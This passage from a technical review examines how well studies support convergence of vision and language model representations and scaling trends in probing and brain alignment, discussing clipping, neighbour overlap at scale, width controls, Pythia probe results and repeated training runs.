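Clipping extreme activations affects the results much more. Both groups follow Huh and colleagues in clipping every coordinate at a fixed threshold for each model and then scaling each row to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the middle-layer trends in BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. CKA also fell from 0.113 to 0.130 above its shuffled average to only 0.007 to 0.014 above it.

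Massive activations are a likely cause of the reversal. A single huge coordinate can account for most of a row's norm, and it may be unrelated to what the caption describes. If so, clipping is the better choice, and the reversed trends are weak evidence about features. But the neighbour trend reverses as well as the CKA trend, so neighbour overlap is sensitive to preprocessing even though it is robust to chance. At the best layers, the Pythia trend that remained after calibration also depends on clipping. Without clipping, calibration reduces the trend from 0.68 to −0.06, mostly because of the largest model.

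### Larger evaluation sets

All these comparisons use about a thousand images. Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and searched for neighbours among many more. For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model, overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Overlap between two image models, or between two text models, stayed stable.

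Their explanation is that two models can agree in a small collection because it has no closer matches to choose from. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models will pick those as neighbours of a car. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick cars photographed from the same angle while the language model picks captions about the same make, so the models no longer agree even though both choices are reasonable.

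When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection's size, overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but not fine structure. This changes how to read the Aristotelian hypothesis, because ten neighbours out of 1,023 are the nearest 1%, which in a varied collection is a broad category. Koepke and colleagues therefore suggest that the "local" agreement that survives calibration and the "global" agreement that disappears reflect the same coarse similarity.

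They also question the trend with capability, which became much weaker with a million pairs and levelled off for recent language models even in the original setup. Their comparison also favours agreement because it matches each image with exactly one caption. Overlap fell when they allowed several valid matches.

Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed k measures overlap at a finer scale as the collection grows, since the ten nearest neighbours move closer to the input. As they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap for vision–language pairs at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But when k was the same share of the collection, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4%, though those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. In a separate preregistered test, they replaced the language models with encoders trained to represent whole sentences, and overlap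 again depended almost only on k's share of the collection.

Other parts of this work were inconclusive. The researchers planned to use a formula to predict overlap at new collection sizes, but every version of the estimator failed a preliminary check, so they never ran the test. Two further predictions, about how steeply overlap falls, remained undecided.

The two groups mostly agree on the facts, and the reply is right that a fall in overlap from 0.135 to 0.008 does not contradict the earlier result, because the two results measure different things. But the change of scale can't fully explain the fall, since overlap does not fall equally for all pairs. Over the same 64-fold increase in images, it hardly changed for two Pythia models trained from different random starts, fell by somewhat more than half for two vision models, and fell by about nine tenths for vision–language pairs. Two identical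 representations would have an overlap of 1 at every scale, so the steep fall for vision–language pairs is evidence that image and text models organise fine detail differently.

Overlap also depends on the layer. Taking the vision features from the last layer instead of the middle one raised the median overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144, with 1,024 images and k = 10. The overlap still fell as the collection grew.

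### How much convergence is left?

Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple mathematical model with two training objectives, representations rank distances in the same order but stretch them differently. This could defend the Aristotelian hypothesis, because neighbours would match exactly even though CKA could be low. But the prediction failed for small image networks trained with the same two objectives, where all 64 pairs of networks disagreed even about neighbours.

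They also looked for such stretching in pretrained vision and language models by finding the function that best converts one model's squared distances into the other's. Allowing any increasing function instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. The models differ in which inputs they place closer together, not just in their units of distance.

Shuffling also cannot correct for similarity that is real but not learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Two untrained networks of similar design can preserve the same resemblances among their input texts. Shuffling one network's inputs destroys that match, so the calibrated score still includes it as genuine similarity. A rising score between language models could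 therefore reflect more similar architectures. This is less of a problem when comparing images with captions, because pixels and words have little surface structure in common.

I think the evidence supports a modest version of convergence. Vision and language models agree about broad categories far more than chance, and in the original setup this agreement rises with the language model's capability. Gröger and colleagues are right that an uncalibrated maximum of CKA scores is poor evidence for such a trend, and LLaMA-1 is a good example. But removing the trend from that maximum doesn't show that overall geometry has stopped converging, as Shi and colleagues correctly argue, since debiased CKA rises clearly with size in BLOOMZ and Pythia.

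It is unclear whether the rise is general. Few families have enough sizes to test it, the two groups' debiased scores conflict, and leaving out one preprocessing step can reverse the sign. There is much less support for the stronger claim that models are approaching a single representation. Even at the coarse scale, the pair that Koepke and colleagues tested shares only about one neighbour in seven, and among 15 million images it shares fewer than one in a hundred.

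## How can width be held fixed, and what does that cost?

The simplest way to rule out width as an explanation is to give every model's activations the same number of dimensions before probing them or measuring their similarity. Researchers do this by keeping only the top principal components, applying a random projection, or sampling neurons. They can also keep all the dimensions and give the probe more training examples when the layer is wider. All four methods can hide a real difference between models or create a false one.

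| Method | What becomes equal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of principal components | Number of columns and probe weights | Weak features disappear |
| Random projection to the same size | Number of columns and probe weights | Features blur together, most of all in layers with many strong directions |
| Equal samples of neurons | Number of columns and probe weights | Features carried by few neurons disappear |
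| Training examples in proportion to width | Examples per probe weight | The wider model's probe gets more labels, even if it doesn't need them |

### A feature that 64 components discard

Suppose a layer in a small model has 60 directions of variance 1, with 3 more units of variance spread over its other directions. A layer in a large model has 8,192 coordinates, with 120 directions of variance 1 and again 3 units spread over the rest. It also has a feature that the small model lacks, a direction along which the activation is +0.5 for true sentences and −0.5 for false ones. With unlimited training data, a linear probe for truth gets 50% accuracy on the small model and 100% on the large one.

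Reducing both layers to 64 principal components keeps 95% of the variance in the small model and 52% in the large one. Truth has a variance of only 0.25, which makes it the 121st component of the large model, so the reduction discards it and both probes score 50%. Keeping 95% of the variance in each model still discards truth in the large model, because that takes only 118 components.

A random projection to 64 columns mixes truth and the 120 strong directions into every column. If the strong directions are Gaussian, the probe on the large model gets about 69%. Sampling 64 neurons gives about the same result if every neuron is a random mixture of all the directions. If a single neuron carries truth, the sample will include that neuron less than 1% of the time.

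*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) predicts brain responses from randomly projected features of vision models. For one small network, scores rose quickly with the number of dimensions and then levelled off, and 30,000 to 50,000 dimensions did as well as no projection. Projecting to that size saves computation, but it would leave a language model's layer of 8,192 coordinates intact, so it could not correct for the layer's width.

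Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, reduced each layer to 64 components before probing models including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They had good reason to, since one of their two datasets has only 384 training examples. They found that the reduction changed the AUROC of a difference-of-averages probe by less than one percentage point. The 64th component explained well below 1% of the variance, so they inferred that later components would add little for their other probes either.

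The inference is weak. In the invented large layer, the 64th component also explains less than 1% of the variance, but the later components together explain 48% and contain the entire truth feature. A difference-of-averages probe is a poor test too, because it gives little weight to low-variance directions.

In practice, probes find useful directions along which activations vary little. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained a probe on GPT-2 to detect tokens that the model predicts worse than its confidence suggests. The top ten principal components captured only 3.7% of the probe's direction.

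One alternative is to choose directions by how well they predict the target. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) did this when predicting brain activity from language models. Accuracy typically peaked with far fewer directions than the layer has coordinates, and was often higher than that of ridge regression on the full layer. Principal components gave no such improvement, so the useful directions were not simply those with the most variance. However, finding useful directions requires fitting more weights in a wider layer, which brings back the advantage that the reduction was meant to remove.

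A drop in score after a reduction is therefore hard to interpret. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual direction of probing by predicting a speech model's activations from properties of the input, including a block of 100 numbers that describes each word. Reducing this block to 25 components, to match the size of the block for sound, left about 57% of its contribution, and reducing it to 10 left 29%. The paper concludes that much of the contribution reflects the number of dimensions. But the discarded components also described the words, so the lost information could also explain the drop.

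### Larger language models and brain recordings

*Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models predict human brain activity better. The final version appeared in September 2026 as *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. The analysis covers 160 electrodes on the brains of eight epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. It uses 20 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2 families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, 6 to 80 layers, and widths from 768 to 8,192.

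For each electrode and layer, Hong and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the brain signal around each word from the model's activations. They then correlated predicted and actual signals on parts of the podcast that they had not used to fit the regression. A model's score is the best correlation over all layers and time shifts, averaged over electrodes.

Hong and colleagues found that scores rose with the logarithm of the parameter count and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Width could have contributed to this, because each regression had about 4,500 training words, or 5.9 per coordinate at width 768 and 0.55 at width 8,192. They chose the penalty separately for every regression, which limits overfitting but doesn't make layers of different widths equivalent.

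Reducing every layer to 50 principal components and fitting them with ordinary least squares holds width fixed. The logarithmic trend appeared again under this control, so differences in width cannot explain all of it. But all 20 models scored significantly lower than they did with ridge regression on the full layer.

In the reviews published with *Scale matters*, one reviewer noted that the drop looked larger for larger models and questioned whether the trend survived. Hong and colleagues replied with a plot of the trend under the control. They suspect that the reduction discards weak features that ridge regression can use. The invented example shows how this could happen, but larger models would also show a larger drop if their extra columns had inflated their original scores.

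The control also removed the penalty, so it changed more than the number of columns. Hong and colleagues also write that they computed the principal components separately for the training and test data. If they used two different sets of components, the weights learned on one set would not quite fit the other, and every model would score lower for a reason unrelated to its features. Ridge regression on components computed from the training words alone would avoid both problems.

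When another reviewer asked for a comparison with untrained models, Hong and colleagues added one for the smallest GPT-Neo model, and the trained version did better at every layer. They did not add one for a large model, so the study can't show how much a wider layer helps by itself. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) offers indirect evidence that it helps little. In that study, random nonlinear features of what people heard predicted brain scans poorly, even when the features had many degrees of freedom. Trained layers with fewer degrees of freedom did much better.

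The reviewers raised two further objections:

- **Plateau or decline.** One reviewer thought that scores fell beyond 13 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues tested this and found a significant decline only for OPT-66B. They suggest that the podcast has too few examples of the rare structures that the largest models learn. A shortage of training words per coordinate could also produce a plateau, and scores for both the smallest and the largest GPT-Neo model rose when the regression had more of the podcast to learn from.
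- **Choice of electrodes.** Hong and colleagues had selected electrodes whose signals GloVe could predict. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that ignores context. The reviewer asked whether larger models simply resemble GloVe more. Hong and colleagues answered that selecting electrodes with a language model would be more circular. Resemblance to GloVe also can't be the whole explanation, because both of the GPT-Neo models they compared with it predicted the signals much better than GloVe did.

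The four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 20 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text. The larger ones did significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. Depth is hard to match across these models. The smallest model's scores peaked about three quarters of the way through its 12 layers, around layer 9. In the largest, most electrodes peaked in the first quarter of its 44 layers, by about layer 11. The layer number of the peak hardly changes, so comparing the two models at the same relative depth would compare different stages of processing.

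### A token budget for every coordinate

Carmichael kept all the coordinates and instead trained most probes on 350 tokens per coordinate, or about 179,000 tokens for Pythia-70M and 1.8 million for Pythia-12B. For a given type of probe, this equalises across models the share of random labellings the probe can fit and, in unpenalised regression, the effect of label noise. It doesn't equalise how much the probe memorises words, which depends on how many distinct words the text contains.

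The probe looks for signs of error that the model's output doesn't reveal. Carmichael first predicted the loss on each token from the model's confidence and the length of its activation vector, then trained a linear probe to tell whether the actual loss was higher or lower than predicted. The score is the rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss, after removing what confidence and length explain. These are the results for Pythia:

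| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from training text | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

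The three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention step) score about 0.10, and all the others score at least 0.208. The score does not follow parameter count, because the 1B model is in the higher group although its size lies between those of the low-scoring models. Width is not the cause either, since the 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide but score differently. Probing other layers or using a nonlinear probe did not raise the low scores much.

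Carmichael attributes the difference to architecture, but the same architecture can give opposite results in other families. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but they score 0.313 and 0.093. The training recipe must therefore matter too, as Carmichael acknowledges.

Giving each model the same number of tokens per coordinate isn't always a fair comparison. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score stayed at about 0.15 from 150 to 450 tokens per coordinate, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.214 at 350, so it would seem clearly better if both models were given 350. When Carmichael gave the smaller model 600, the difference disappeared. The low scores at small budgets also varied little when Carmichael retrained the probe, so a small error bar did not mean that the probe had enough data.

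The opposite error is possible when a feature lies in a few strong directions. A probe then needs about the same number of examples at any width, so scaling the data with width gives the wider model's probe more labels than it needs. Plotting each model's score against the amount of training data would reveal both problems.

### Too few models to separate the causes

Researchers can sometimes avoid these corrections by comparing models of the same width, such as Pythia-1B and 1.4B, but such pairs are rare and differ in depth. Across the eight Pythia sizes, the logarithms of width and parameter count have a correlation of 0.99, so a regression on both would give each effect a standard error about nine times as large as if the two were uncorrelated. In the GPT-Neo subset, width and depth both rise with size, so four scores are not enough to tell which of them matters.

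In many families, the larger models also train on more text. Pythia trains every size on the same text, which removes this difference but doesn't bring all the models to the same stage of training. The smallest Pythia models peak in accuracy and then get worse during training, so they may be at a disadvantage when final versions are compared.

Having few model sizes also limits what any test can show. With three sizes, as in LLaMA-1, the exact one-sided p-value is 1/6 even if the score rises with every increase in size. The lowest possible p-value is 1/24 with four sizes and 1/120 with five. Measuring more electrodes or test sentences doesn't lower these limits. It can establish that one model scores higher than another, but not that size is the reason.

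Carmichael's p-value has a related problem, which is that it is valid only if Carmichael singled out the configuration of 24 layers and 16 heads in advance. The two Pythia models with that configuration have the lowest scores, and there are 28 ways to pick two of the eight sizes, so the p-value is 1/28, or 0.036. But two other pairs also share a number of layers or heads. The 2.8B and 6.9B models have 32 of each, and the 70M and 1B models both have 8 heads. If either pair had scored lowest, someone could have attributed the low scores to its configuration instead. The probability that one of the three pairs would score lowest by chance is 3/28, or 0.11. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from this suite which of the two numbers matters, if either does.

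### Repeated training runs as a yardstick

Two models of the same size can differ by chance, because training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order. A difference between sizes means little unless it is larger than the difference between runs at one size.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the data to check this for small models. They trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. They then trained probes for seven properties, such as part of speech, sentiment and topic. Average probe scores consistently improved with size. Description length gave a more mixed picture. Relative to an untrained network of the same size, the larger models needed shorter codes for properties related to meaning, by 5 to 10 percentage points, but about the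 same for grammatical ones.

Suppose the probe accuracies of different runs at each size have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the larger size scores 3 points higher. With one run per size, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 3. With ten runs per size, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/10), or 0.9 points, and the same gap is more than three times as large. An exact test can also give much smaller p-values with ten runs per size, because there are 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten. With three runs per size there are only 20 ways, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05.

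A single run can also be an outlier. Two of the ten 410M runs had spikes in their training loss and unusually low accuracy on standard tasks. A study that picked one of the ten at random would have a one-in-five chance of using an outlier.

Retraining only the probe does not measure chance variation from training the model itself. Carmichael trained seven probes per Pythia model, and the standard deviation of their scores was at most 0.012. But the 1.4B model's score went from 0.113 to 0.214, then down to 0.125, at three successive measurements during training. The middle score would have passed Carmichael's threshold of 0.21 for a healthy signal. Changes were smaller near the end of training, but the 1B model still rose from 0.206 to 0.246 between its last two measurements.

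The version of the 1.4B model trained without duplicate text is the closest thing to a repeated run in Carmichael's study. Its score of 0.100 makes it less likely that the low score at that size is due to chance. The ten public runs at 410 million parameters would allow a stronger test, since all of them should score low if the configuration causes the low score.

Repeated runs are expensive, so van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters. For larger models, researchers can compare several late checkpoints of one run to see how much a score drifts, but these checkpoints share the same starting weights and so probably understate the variation between runs. Even with many runs per size, researchers can't identify the cause of a difference, because every run of the larger model is also wider or deeper.
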